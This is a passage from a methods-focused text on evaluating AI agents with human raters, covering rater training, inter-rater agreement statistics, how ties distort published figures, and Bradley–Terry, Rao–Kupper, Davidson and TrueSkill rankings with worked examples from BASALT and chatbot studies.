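| Away from the goal, collecting two coins | −3 + 2 = −1 | −1 − 13 + 50 = 36 | 40 − 36 = 4 |
| Straight towards the goal | −3 | −3 − 7 + 50 = 40 | 40 − 40 = 0 |

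Both models turn the difference between the paths into a probability with the same formula:

P(first path preferred) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>)

For partial return, *d* is the first path's points minus the second's. This gives *d* = 2, so 88% of people are predicted to prefer the coins. For regret, *d* is the second path's regret minus the first's. This gives *d* = −4, so only 2% are predicted to prefer them.

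In the first experiment, the researchers showed either the points or the regret for each path next to it, without telling people to use the number. The points group had 39 people, the regret group had 43, and a control group that saw neither number had 42. Each display moved people's answers towards the rule it matched (p < 0.01).

Real raters can't have such a display, because nobody knows the true score of a waterfall. The second experiment therefore taught people to work out one of the two figures and practise using it. The ten people in each group judged 50 pairs each, and again both groups' choices moved towards the rule they were taught (p < 0.01). The researchers also changed the question on the form to suit each rule, so the effect isn't due to the teaching alone.

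In a third experiment, people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged a different game, about a spaceship. The partial return rule carried over (p < 0.01), but the regret rule didn't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since regret is harder to calculate and people in that group reported more trouble concentrating. Raters trained on one task may therefore not apply the same rule to another.

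A fourth experiment changed only the question. Answers moved towards the intended rule, but the shift was statistically significant only for some combinations of rule and game. Wording seems to have a weaker effect than training, though changing it takes almost no effort.

The p-values suggest that the shifts are unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't measure how large the shifts are. They may also overstate the evidence, because the test in the second experiment apparently treated the 500 answers per group as independent. Those answers came from only ten people, and one person's answers tend to be similar. Closer conformity to the taught rule did not always improve the AI's performance. Reward models trained on answers from people who had learned the regret rule led to near-perfect play more often than those trained on the control group's answers, but teaching partial return gave comparatively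 poor results.

Even a remark about a study's purpose can change raters' answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people responded differently when they believed their answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. All raters in a study should therefore get the same explanation of how the researchers will use their answers.

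### Whether training replaces judgement

Such training may increase agreement by replacing the raters' judgement with the researchers'. If researchers told raters always to choose the longer video, the raters would agree perfectly, but their answers would be worthless.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't try to change what people value, only how people turn those values into an answer. This is convincing for their game, because everyone had learned the same scoring and the two rules are different ways of applying it to a short clip. Without a rule, one person may judge the points collected and another the quality of the decisions, and neither the researchers nor the reward model can distinguish the two.

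The reply is weaker for tasks with no defined goal. In the waterfall task, asking raters to judge the whole video, not just the ending, clarifies the question. But if raters are told to prefer wide waterfalls, they follow a rule that a program could apply without them, instead of using their own taste, which the researchers wanted to measure.

The rating criteria in the EvalAgent study come close to this second kind of instruction. When two plans are equally complete, one can win on quality by being at least 50 lines shorter, and the criteria also favour systems that write shorter code in fewer files. The developers had instructed EvalAgent to write short code in few files too. There are good reasons to value concise code, but part of the experts' preference for EvalAgent must come from the similarity between its instructions and theirs.

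Researchers can check for this by giving some of the pairs to a second group of raters whose only instructions are the task description. If the trained raters agree with each other more often and the same agents win, the training has probably removed confusion. If different agents win, the researchers have to decide whether their rule or the untrained raters' view is closer to what they want to measure, and they can't decide that from the higher agreement.

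### A model instruction for the waterfall task

The instruction below lets raters judge beauty for themselves and specifies how to judge everything else. Other researchers could order its priorities differently. All its questions apply to every pair, so it has no "not applicable" answer.

> Each player should build a beautiful waterfall and then take a good picture of it. The moment a player throws a snowball counts as the picture. Watch both videos to the end. First, answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" to two questions about each player: did they make a waterfall, and does the picture show a waterfall they made? Then score each player from 1 to 5, using the written criteria. Next, compare who chose the better location for a waterfall, who took the better picture of their own waterfall, and who did better overall. Choose "much better" or "slightly better" for one side if you see a difference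 that matters for the question, even if both players did badly. Choose "tie" if you could judge both players and see no such difference. Choose "neither did this" for location if neither player made a waterfall, and for the picture if neither photographed a waterfall of their own. This answer isn't available for the overall question. Choose "cannot tell" if darkness or a fault in the video hides something you need to see. For the overall question, making a waterfall matters most, then the picture, then efficient movement. A player who made a waterfall but missed the picture did better than one who photographed a natural waterfall. Use your own taste to decide what is beautiful.

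## Measuring how far raters agree

Raters who follow the same instructions sometimes give different answers about the same episodes. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often, or how closely, their answers match. Different ways of calculating it can give very different results for the same answers. How ties are treated can change the result more than using better raters would.

### Four ways to measure agreement

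*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. It is easy to understand, but the agreement expected by chance varies. Two people who answer at random match half the time if there are two equally common answers and a third of the time if there are three. If both randomly label 95% of episodes as failures, they will match on about 90% of episodes.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Let *p*<sub>o</sub> be the observed agreement, and let *p*<sub>e</sub> be the agreement expected if each rater kept their own mix of answers but assigned them to items at random. Then:

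κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub>/*D*<sub>e</sub>

Here *D*<sub>o</sub> is the average disagreement between answers about the same item, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the average disagreement between any two answers in the study. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if each judged only some of the items. Researchers choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. For answers such as "left" and "tie", every mismatch can count as 1. For scores, the usual choice is the square of the difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 3 against a 4.

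*Correlation* measures how closely two raters' scores follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. It ignores constant differences in leniency. If one rater gives three episodes 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, their raw agreement is zero, their correlation is 1 and their alpha is 0.55. If researchers use the scores only to decide which episode in each pair is better, the two raters agree every time.

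| What the raters provide | Suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no about one episode | Kappa, with raw agreement shown separately for each answer | One answer is often much more common. |
| A winner or a tie, from the same two raters | Kappa | Chance agreement depends on how often each rater declares a tie. |
| A winner or a tie, from many raters who each judge some pairs | Alpha, counting all mismatches equally | Few raters have judged the same pairs. |
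| "Much better" or "slightly better" | Alpha for ordered answers | Differing on the margin is less serious than naming opposite winners. |
| Scores that must mean the same from every rater | Alpha with squared differences | Leniency counts as disagreement. |
| Scores used only to order episodes | Correlation | Constant leniency doesn't affect the order. |

### One hundred pairs with and without ties

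Suppose two raters judge the same 100 pairs and can answer A, B or tie. In 20 pairs, one answers A and the other answers tie, and in another 10, one answers B and the other answers tie. In five, they pick opposite winners. The table splits each kind of disagreement evenly between the two raters, so it contains half pairs.

| | Second rater: A | Second rater: tie | Second rater: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
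| First rater: A | 30 | 10 | 2.5 | 42.5 |
| First rater: tie | 10 | 15 | 5 | 30 |
| First rater: B | 2.5 | 5 | 20 | 27.5 |

The raters agree on 30 + 15 + 20 = 65 of the 100 pairs, so raw agreement is 65%. Chance agreement is 0.425² + 0.30² + 0.275² = 0.346, which gives a kappa of (0.65 − 0.346)/(1 − 0.346) = 0.46.

If we leave out every pair in which either rater declared a tie, 55 pairs remain. The raters name the same winner in 50 of them, so raw agreement is 91%. Chance agreement is also higher, at 0.517, but kappa still rises to 0.81. The increase comes entirely from excluding the other 45 pairs, which contained 30 of the 35 disagreements.

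When both raters named a winner, they chose the same one 91% of the time. The 65% figure also counts whether they agreed that there was a winner. In most of their disagreements, one rater named a winner and the other didn't, which can happen just because one of them needs to see a larger difference before choosing. Kappa is 0.55 if each of these cases counts as half a disagreement. Clearer instructions about when to declare a tie might remove many of these cases, but would do little about the five pairs where the raters named opposite winners.

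### Comparing scores with pairwise answers

Zheng and colleagues report that their Minecraft raters' scores for the same episode correlated at 0.83 for task progress and 0.69 for creativity. A correlation of 0.83 is not comparable to 83% agreement on winners, because random scores have a correlation of 0, while random choices between two possible winners match 50% of the time.

The correlation between two raters' scores can be converted approximately into how often they agree on pairwise comparisons. If scores follow a normal distribution and researchers draw pairs of episodes at random, two raters whose scores correlate at *r* will pick the same winner with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

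| Correlation between two raters' scores | Expected agreement on the winner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.69 | 74% |
| 0.83 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

That 0.83 converts to something close to 83% is a coincidence, as the other rows show.

Converting a correlation into expected agreement on the winner is also unreliable for real studies. The Minecraft scores covered about 50 tasks, and raters can agree that an episode of an easy task went better than one of a hard task without agreeing about two attempts at the same task. If half of the variation that the raters share came from differences between tasks, the correlation within a task would be only 0.71, and expected agreement would fall from 81% to 75%. When the scores come from many people, differences in leniency can make the conversion underestimate agreement, because they lower the correlation but don't change which of two episodes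 each person scores higher.

To compare absolute ratings fairly with pairwise comparisons, researchers have to put the answers into the same form. Each rater scores both episodes in a pair, and researchers derive a winner from that rater's two scores, or a tie if the scores are equal. They then calculate agreement on these derived answers the same way as for direct comparisons of the same pairs. They should report the number of ties for both formats, because a scale with few steps produces many equal scores.

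*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used this conversion for an automatic judge. GPT-4, then a leading language model, either compared two chatbot answers directly or scored each separately, and the researchers turned the scores into winners. On the first of two questions in each conversation, the two methods looked equally good when ties were left out, each matching people's choices 85% of the time. With ties included, direct comparison matched people's choices 66% of the time and scoring 60%. The judge and the person both named a winner in 64% of cases with direct comparison and 58% with scoring.

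### How ties affect published figures

The same study measured how often its 58 raters, mostly graduate students, agreed when comparing answers from six chatbots. On the first question, two raters agreed 63% of the time with ties included and 81% with ties excluded. On the second, they agreed 67% and 82% of the time. Agreement is higher without ties partly because raters have fewer options. If each option is equally common, chance agreement is 33% with ties and 50% without them. After correcting for chance, agreement on the first question is still higher without ties, at 0.62 compared with 0.44.

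Leaving out ties cut the votes behind the first-question figure by a third, from 721 to 479. The published percentages imply that when at least one of two raters declared a tie, both did so only about a quarter to a third of the time. Raters thus agreed much more reliably on a winner than on a tie.

Zheng and colleagues report that their automatic judge agreed with people 91.5% of the time. That is higher than any of these figures, but it measures something different because it covers only the 236 pairs with a winner. The researchers don't say how many other pairs they removed. If their raters had declined to name a winner as often as BASALT's did (37% of the time), the researchers would have removed about 140 pairs.

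In the 100 pairs, the first rater names a winner in 70, and the second names the same winner in 50 of those, so agreement under their rule is 71%. If the second rater had to choose a winner in the 15 pairs they called ties, and guessed, agreement would rise to 82%. The same two raters can therefore produce figures of 65%, 71%, 82% or 91%, depending on how ties are treated.

The 91.5% is the average of six F1 scores, one for each dimension, not a share of pairs. An F1 score for the answer "A is better" combines how often the judge was right when it chose A with how often it chose A when A was better. Suppose A is better in 80 of 100 pairs and a judge always chooses A. The judge is right 80% of the time, but its F1 score is 89% for "A is better" and 0% for "B is better".

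Averaging also hides differences between tasks. The judge's 84 for task progress is an average of 100 for survival, 100 for exploration, 85 for building, 73 for mining and 62 for crafting. There are 236 pairs across the five types, so each score is based on fewer than 50 pairs on average. For someone who wants an automatic judge for crafting tasks, the 62 is more relevant than the 91.5%.

An automatic judge can also look better because it rarely declares a tie. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) compares people's votes with two automatic methods. One uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to pick the better reply, and the other checks which pieces of information ("nuggets") each reply contains. GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25% of cases, even though both replies were poor in some of the cases it judged.

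| | GPT-4.1 | Nugget method |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner as the person | 2,298 | 1,862 |
| Opposite winner | 1,102 | 817 |
| Agreement when both named a winner | 68% | 70% |

GPT-4.1 picked the same winner as the person more often, but it also picked the opposite winner more often. In cases where both picked a winner, its agreement with the person was slightly lower. A reader needs both counts to see this, and the share of ties explains why the counts are so high.

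### Rare successes and groups of raters

When measuring agreement on absolute ratings, the main problem is usually that one answer is much more common than the other. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Group, 2020), people watched replays of agents in a virtual playroom, where a "setter" gave an instruction, such as to put a toy on the bed, and a "solver" tried to carry it out. Raters marked each episode as a success or failure, and several people rated some of the episodes. For episodes played by humans, individual marks matched the majority 88% of the time for one role and 92% for the other, though the paper's text and table assign these figures to opposite roles.

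One agent couldn't see the room and succeeded as a solver only 2.27% of the time. Individual marks of its episodes matched the majority in 98.22% of cases, but a rater who marked every episode as a failure would have done almost as well. The group therefore also calculated *balanced accuracy*, the average of the agreement rates for successes and for failures, which was 84.33%. Given these figures, individual marks must have matched the majority about 99% of the time for failures but only about 70% of the time for successes. Raters therefore agreed least on the rare successes, which are the episodes that matter most for a weak agent.

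Matching a majority is also easier than matching another person, because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority. If three raters decide by tossing coins, each rater matches the majority 75% of the time, while any two raters match each other only 50% of the time. If three people had rated each playroom episode, an 88% match with the majority would mean two raters agreed about 75% of the time.

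Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GameGo*, avoided this problem by comparing raters directly with one another. In their study, AI coding agents built browser games, and six experts played two games from start to finish and chose the better one or declared a tie. The experts played the games themselves instead of watching recordings, but the calculation is the same for episodes. If *n*<sub>W</sub>, *n*<sub>T</sub> and *n*<sub>L</sub> are the numbers of experts who answered win, tie and loss for one of the games, the agreement on that pair is:

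*A* = [*n*<sub>W</sub>(*n*<sub>W</sub> − 1) + *n*<sub>T</sub>(*n*<sub>T</sub> − 1) + *n*<sub>L</sub>(*n*<sub>L</sub> − 1)] / 30

*A* is the share of the 15 possible pairs of experts in which both gave the same answer. If five experts choose one game and the sixth chooses the other, *A* is 67%, although 83% of the experts chose the same game.

By this strict measure, agreement averaged 82.5%, 81.7% and 84.7% in three sets of comparisons, with ties counted as a separate answer. An average of 81.7% means the experts were unanimous on at least 45% of the pairs. But many contests were one-sided, which makes agreement by chance more likely. The set with 81.7% agreement tested three ways of describing a game to the coding agent. In that set, 66% of answers were wins for the description listed first, 19% were ties and 15% were losses. With that mix, chance agreement is 49% and kappa is about 0.64.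 This is well above the chance-corrected 0.44 for the chatbot raters with ties included, although the two studies used different materials and chance corrections.

Raters agree more often when one agent is much better than the other, because the choice is easier. In the 2023 chatbot study, GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70% of decisive answers when two chatbots were closely matched, and on nearly all of them when one was much stronger. A study can therefore raise its agreement rate by including pairs of agents with very different abilities, without making its verdicts on close contests any more reliable.

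### When disagreement is information

Raters may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because more than one answer is reasonable. The Interactive Agents Group gives both explanations for its raters' disagreements. Some people misread the instruction or weren't paying attention, while others may have had a different idea of how close two objects must be to count as "near" each other. The group didn't try to separate these cases.

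Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task *indeterminate* if several answers to the same item can be correct. They distinguish three reasons raters' answers vary: raters interpret the item differently, they make errors, or they consider several answers reasonable but have to pick one. To identify the third case, they propose letting raters tick every answer they find reasonable, and they call the ticked answers a *response set*.

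A single choice doesn't show whether the rater would also have accepted the other answer. In the running example, suppose 100 raters have to choose between the left agent, which built a waterfall, and the right agent, which took the better picture. The table gives two possible explanations for the same result, assuming that raters who accept either answer toss a coin.

| | Many raters accept either answer | Raters hold opposite views |
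|---|---|---|
| Only "left" is reasonable | 60 | 80 |
| Only "right" is reasonable | 0 | 20 |
| Either is reasonable | 40 | 0 |
| Forced choices, left to right | 80 to 20 | 80 to 20 |
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 68% |
| Raters who accept "left" | 100 | 80 |
| Agreement of raters with themselves if asked again | 80% | 100% |

The forced choices are the same in both cases, so no agreement statistic calculated from them can distinguish the two. Yet everybody would accept the verdict "left" in one case, and a fifth of raters would reject it in the other. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that, even if raters make no errors, their single choices show what they find acceptable only if the form has a separate answer for each combination of acceptable answers. A yes-or-no question therefore needs a "maybe" option, with raters told to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

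A tie button doesn't fully solve this for comparisons, because raters also use it when they think the two episodes are equally good. Asking raters the same question again after a few weeks is another partial test. Raters who give the same answer twice probably hold a stable view, while those who change their answer may be careless or may have found both answers acceptable all along.

Guerdan and colleagues show that ignoring the possibility of more than one acceptable answer can lead researchers to choose the wrong automatic judge. In their simulations, a form that let raters select any combination of acceptable answers worked as well for choosing judges with one rating per item as an ordinary form did with three. They then tested five language models on comments that people had rated for toxicity. In one scenario, the model that agreed best with the majority answer matched people's decisions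 about whether to block a comment only 55% of the time, while another model matched them 84% of the time.

The toxicity data didn't contain response sets, so the researchers had to assume how often people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The result above assumes 30%. If the figure is 10%, the model that agrees best with the majority is also the best at deciding what to block. The study shows that the choice of judge can depend on a rate researchers rarely measure, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

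When raters disagree about an agent's behaviour, the right response depends on the question they were asked. Whether a player emptied a bucket is a matter of fact, so someone should watch the recording again. If raters disagree about whether a trickle counts as a waterfall, the instructions need a better definition. But if 60 people prefer one waterfall and 40 prefer another, the result to report is that split. Replacing it with a majority verdict discards the views of 40 people, and an automatic judge trained or tested on the verdict would be trained or tested without them. The lower correlation for creativity in Minecraft may partly reflect such differences in taste.

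### What a study should report

A percentage for agreement can't be interpreted without the answers behind it. A study that compares pairs should report at least the share of each answer, agreement with and without ties, and the number of pairs it left out of each calculation. "Both bad" and "cannot tell" need their own shares. For the 100 pairs above, this takes only a few lines:

Two raters independently judged 100 pairs. Of their 200 answers, 42.5% were A, 27.5% were B and 30% were ties. They gave the same answer on 65 pairs (kappa 0.46). Both named a winner in 55 pairs, and they agreed on 50 of those (91%, kappa 0.81). The second calculation leaves out the 15 pairs that both raters called ties and the 30 that only one did.

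Readers also need to know how the researchers selected the pairs, how many people judged each one, and whether the figure compares raters with one another or with a majority. Results from small samples need a margin of error, which is about 9 percentage points for the 65%, about 8 for the 91%, and about 0.14 for the kappa of 0.46. If raters answered separate questions about each dimension, researchers need to report agreement on each question, because an average may not show that people barely agree on one of them.

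Publishing every rater's answer to every pair is better than publishing only a single agreement percentage, because other researchers can then recalculate agreement under a different rule for ties.

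## Turning the answers into a ranking of agents

Ranking agents requires a score for each one, but raters compare pairs of episodes. Most studies convert these comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one. These models treat wins in much the same way but ties differently, which can change an agent's lead by tens of points or reverse the order of two agents.

### The Bradley–Terry model

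The model gives each agent a positive strength, λ. The probability that agent A beats agent B is:

P(A beats B) = λ<sub>A</sub> / (λ<sub>A</sub> + λ<sub>B</sub>)

An agent twice as strong as its opponent therefore wins two thirds of the time. With *s* = ln λ, the formula becomes 1/(1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>), so only the difference between the two values of *s* matters. Published rankings often use the Elo scale from chess, on which A's lead is 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(λ<sub>A</sub>/λ<sub>B</sub>) points. Odds of two to one correspond to a lead of about 120 points, and odds of ten to one to a lead of 400.

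To fit the model, a program searches for the strengths that make the recorded answers most probable. These strengths give predictions even for pairs of agents that no one compared directly. If A beats B two to one and B beats C two to one, A should beat C four to one.

The model ranks all agents in a single order, but real preferences may not fit one. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) gives the example of a judge who prefers B to C, C to D, and D to B. If the margins are equal, the model has to give all three the same strength. The model also fails when an agent has won every comparison, because no finite strength is high enough for it. Atreya and colleagues avoid this in their robot rankings with a penalty that pulls extreme strengths towards zero.

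### Four treatments of ties

The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't allow for ties. The simplest solution is to drop them and fit the model to the answers that pick a winner. Another is to count each tie as half a win for each agent, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes as an earlier approach to ranking chatbots. A set of lecture slides, *Extended Bradley-Terry models* (2010), calls the half-win rule a "crude" approximation to models that include ties.

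There are two well-known models of that kind. Rao and Kupper published theirs in 1967:

P(A wins) = λ<sub>A</sub> / (λ<sub>A</sub> + θλ<sub>B</sub>)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)λ<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>B</sub> / [(λ<sub>A</sub> + θλ<sub>B</sub>)(λ<sub>B</sub> + θλ<sub>A</sub>)]

The probability that B wins is the first formula with A and B swapped. The extra parameter, θ, is at least 1, and when it equals 1 the model allows no ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that a rater perceives the true difference between the agents plus some noise, and declares a tie if the result is too small to notice, with ln θ as the threshold. The earlier raters who ignored gaps under 0.5 points followed the same rule, except that the noise here follows a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

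Davidson's model dates from 1970:

P(A wins) = λ<sub>A</sub> / (λ<sub>A</sub> + λ<sub>B</sub> + ν√(λ<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>))

P(tie) = ν√(λ<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>) / (λ<sub>A</sub> + λ<sub>B</sub> + ν√(λ<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>))

Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom, which here means that the ratio of A's wins to B's wins should equal λ<sub>A</sub>/λ<sub>B</sub> whether or not raters can declare a tie. The parameter ν sets how readily ties occur, but it is not a threshold. Two equally strong agents tie with probability ν/(2 + ν). Some papers, including the one by Chen, Yang and colleagues, write 2ν in place of ν, so their values of ν are half as large.

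### One hundred comparisons, four leads

Suppose A wins 40 comparisons, B wins 20, and 40 are ties. Dropping the ties gives a strength ratio of 40/20 = 2. Counting each tie as half a win for each agent gives A 60 points and B 40, a ratio of 1.5.

For two agents, the Rao–Kupper model has a short solution. A's odds of winning a comparison are 40 to 60, and B's are 20 to 80. The strength ratio is the square root of the ratio between these odds:

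√[(40/60) / (20/80)] = 1.63

Under the model, θ × 1.63 must also equal the odds against a win for B, which are 4, so θ = 2.45. In Davidson's model, the strength ratio is again 40/20 = 2, and ν = 40/√(40 × 20) = 1.41.

Suppose that in 30 of the 40 ties, raters meant that neither agent did anything relevant. The last column of the table shows A's lead without those 30 answers.

| Treatment of ties | Strength ratio | A's lead on the Elo scale | Ties that A would win in a forced choice | A's lead with 30 ties set aside |
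|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 2.00 | 120 | 27 of 40 | 120 |
| Count half a win each | 1.50 | 70 | 20 of 40 | 102 |
| Rao–Kupper | 1.63 | 85 | 22 of 40 | 105 |
| Davidson | 2.00 | 120 | 27 of 40 | 120 |

The fourth column shows why the leads differ. Each way of handling ties implies a guess about what raters would have answered if forced to choose. Counting a tie as half a win for each agent splits the ties evenly. Dropping ties assumes they would have split two to one, like the decisive answers, and Davidson's model implies the same split because of the choice axiom. Under the Rao–Kupper model, a tie means that the rater perceived only a small gap, so the ties would have favoured the stronger agent only slightly.

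For ties between episodes that look alike, the Rao–Kupper guess seems the most realistic of the four, because raters who can hardly see a difference are unlikely to favour the better agent as strongly as raters who see one clearly. But raters also declare ties for other reasons, and no formula can recover those reasons from the number of ties.

The results of these treatments differ more as the number of ties grows. With 4,000 ties instead of 40, A's lead would be 2 points if ties were counted as half-wins and 61 under Rao–Kupper, but still 120 if ties were dropped or under Davidson. With only two agents, ties in Davidson's model affect the estimate of ν but not the estimated strengths.

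The leads also don't all describe the same quantity. The 70-point lead corresponds to A's 60% share of the available points, and the 120-point lead to its 67% share of the decisive answers. A reader who finds a lead of 70 in one paper and 120 in another can't tell which agent is further ahead without knowing how each paper handled ties.

Setting aside the 30 answers brings the four results closer together, because the methods treat ties differently and fewer ties remain. The lead under Davidson's model stays the same, but its tie parameter ν falls from 1.41 to 0.35, which lowers the probability of a tie between equal agents from 41% to 15%. The Rao–Kupper probabilities are nearly the same, at 42% and 16%.

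Setting these answers aside is also an assumption. It makes sense when the question is which agent chose the better location for a waterfall, because a pair in which neither agent built one contains no evidence about their taste in locations. But when the question is which agent did better overall, two agents that stood still did equally badly, and there is a good case for counting a tie. Researchers can only make this choice if the form records the answer separately.

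Seymour and Hernandez (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties*, similarly separated ties from skipped pairs in a study outside AI. They asked people who work on preventing abuse which of two districts had the higher risk. In one county, participants could name a district, answer that the risks were about equal, or skip the pair. Of the 877 comparisons recorded there, 122 were ties. The researchers fitted a Rao–Kupper model with outcomes for wins and ties but not skips, so skipping a pair didn't count as evidence that the districts had similar risk.

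With only 100 comparisons, chance matters more than the treatment of ties. The 120-point lead comes from 60 decisive answers and has a margin of error of about 93 points, while the difference between dropping ties and counting them as half-wins is 50 points. With 10,000 comparisons in the same proportions, the margin would shrink to about 9 points but the 50-point difference would remain, so the treatment of ties matters more in large studies.

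### When the treatment changes the order

All four treatments pick the same leader when there are two agents, but they may pick different leaders when there are three. Suppose A and B have each been compared with a third agent, C, 100 times but never with each other. A beats C 30 times, loses 10 times and ties 60 times. B beats C 60 times, loses 30 times and ties 10 times.

| Treatment of ties | A's lead over C | B's lead over C | Ranked first |
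|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 191 | 120 | A, by 70 points |
| Count half a win each | 70 | 108 | B, by 37 points |
| Davidson | 112 | 171 | B, by 59 points |
| Rao–Kupper | 70 | 152 | B, by 82 points |

Dropping ties puts A first, because A wins three quarters of its decisive answers against C and B wins only two thirds. The other treatments count A's many ties as evidence that A is close to C. Davidson's model now differs from dropping ties because it must use the same ν for both pairs.

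That shared parameter is a weak point of both tie models. They assume that raters are equally ready to declare a tie whichever agents they watch, so tie rates differ only because some pairs are closer in strength than others. In this example, the two fitted models predict tie rates between 32% and 37% for pairs that tied 60% and 10% of the time. A misfit that large means that something other than strength is affecting the tie rates. Comparing predicted with observed tie rates takes a few minutes and should be routine.

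Two findings suggest that such misfits occur in real data. Tang and colleagues found that chatbot draws depended more on the question than on how close the models' ratings were, and the BASALT draw rates ranged from 28% to 44% across tasks. A separate tie parameter for each task would help with differences between tasks, but not with an agent that often stands still.

In the example, which agent should rank first depends on what the 60 ties between A and C were. If raters saw two equally good waterfalls in those pairs, B should rank first. If neither agent did anything relevant in any of the 60, setting them aside puts A first by 83 points, even when ties count as half-wins.

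When every pair of agents is compared equally often, counting each tie as half a win always gives the same ranking as Davidson's model, with agents ordered by total points. The two methods can produce different orders when a study chooses pairs adaptively, as BASALT did.

### TrueSkill and the BASALT scores

BASALT's organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft researchers built to match players in online Xbox games. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel describe a system that stores two numbers for each player: an estimate of their skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. A player's performance in any one game is normally distributed around their skill, with standard deviation β. A player wins if their performance exceeds the opponent's by more than a *draw margin*, ε, and the game is a draw if the difference is smaller. The draw margin plays the same role as ln θ in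 the Rao–Kupper model, but with normal noise.

Herbrich and colleagues set the margin from the share of games that end in draws:

share of draws = 2Φ(ε/(√2 × β)) − 1

On the Xbox scale, where β is 4.17, the 28% draw rate on BASALT's cave task would give a margin of 2.1, and the 44% rate on the pen task would give about 3.5. The formula assumes that players are evenly matched. Mismatched players draw less often, so the formula makes the margin too small when many games are mismatches. In *Extensions to the core model*, Winn instead estimates the margin from the results, along with the players' skills.

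A new player on the Xbox scale starts with a skill score of 25 and an uncertainty of 8.3. Suppose two new agents are compared with a draw margin of 2.1. If one wins, their scores become 29.8 and 20.2, and the uncertainty of each falls to 7.1. If they draw, both scores stay at 25, but the uncertainty falls further, to 6.5. A draw gives a more precise estimate of the gap between two players than a win does, because a win could come from a lead of any size. This makes sense for evenly matched players, but a draw between two agents that never touched their buckets also counts as evidence that they are equally skilled at making waterfalls.

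Milani and colleagues chose TrueSkill over Elo because it reports uncertainty and can handle contests between more than two agents. BASALT needed one overall winner from four tasks, so the organisers computed TrueSkill scores for each task and then put them on a common scale:

normalised score = (*x* − *m*) / max(*SD*, 1)

Here *x* is the agent's estimated skill on the task, and *m* and *SD* are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' estimates on that task. An agent's overall score is the average over the four tasks. Dividing by the standard deviation stops a task with widely spread scores from dominating the overall score. But if all agents behave alike, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns random differences into large ones. The organisers therefore never divided by less than 1.

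The 2021 house task shows what this floor prevents. The normalised scores of all 11 entries lay within 0.30 points of each other, while the typical uncertainty of a single TrueSkill estimate was about 0.7, so the differences were mostly noise. The table shows Shah and colleagues' published normalised scores for the top four teams. The last column is recalculated from these by dividing each task's scores by their actual standard deviation.

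| Team | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average with the floor | Average without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 1.28 |
| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| mina | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The floor is appropriate for the house-building task. Without it, KAIROS would have dropped from first to fourth, and mina would have risen to third, largely because of its 0.18 on that task.

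The floor also applied to the cave and pen tasks, though, where the standard deviations were about 0.55 and 0.75 and the differences between teams were larger. If the organisers had used the floor only for the house task, obsidian would have won with 0.91, ahead of NotYourRL with 0.77 and KAIROS with 0.63. The floor gives more weight to tasks on which agents differ a lot, and KAIROS was far ahead on one such task. This is a defensible way to pick a winner, but it changes how much each task counts as well as protecting against noise. Shah and colleagues accept that a second evaluation might have ranked the top three differently.

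These scores also can't be compared between years. KAIROS won in 2021 with 0.67 and a team called GoUp won in 2022 with 0.73, but each score is relative to the agents in that year's pool. (The text of the 2022 report gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, which doesn't match the table in the same report, where its four scores add up to 2.91 and average 0.73.)

### Adding the difficulty of the task

In BASALT, every comparison within a ranking concerned the same task. RoboArena's evaluators made up their own tasks, so one pair of robot policies might meet over closing a drawer and another over unplugging a cable. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for difficulty. In their model, the probability that policy A solves a task is:

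*p*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s*<sub>A</sub> + *o*<sub>A</sub> − *d*)</sup>)

Here *s*<sub>A</sub> is the policy's overall strength, *d* is the difficulty of the task, and *o*<sub>A</sub> is an adjustment for a policy that is unusually good or bad at that type of task. A beats B if A solves the task and B doesn't, which happens with probability *p*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>).

The table applies this to a policy with a strength of 1 and another with a strength of 0, without adjustments.

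| Task | A solves it | B solves it | Only A does | Only B does | Both or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy (*d* = −4) | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 97.6% |
| Medium (*d* = 0.5) | 62% | 38% | 39% | 14% | 47% |
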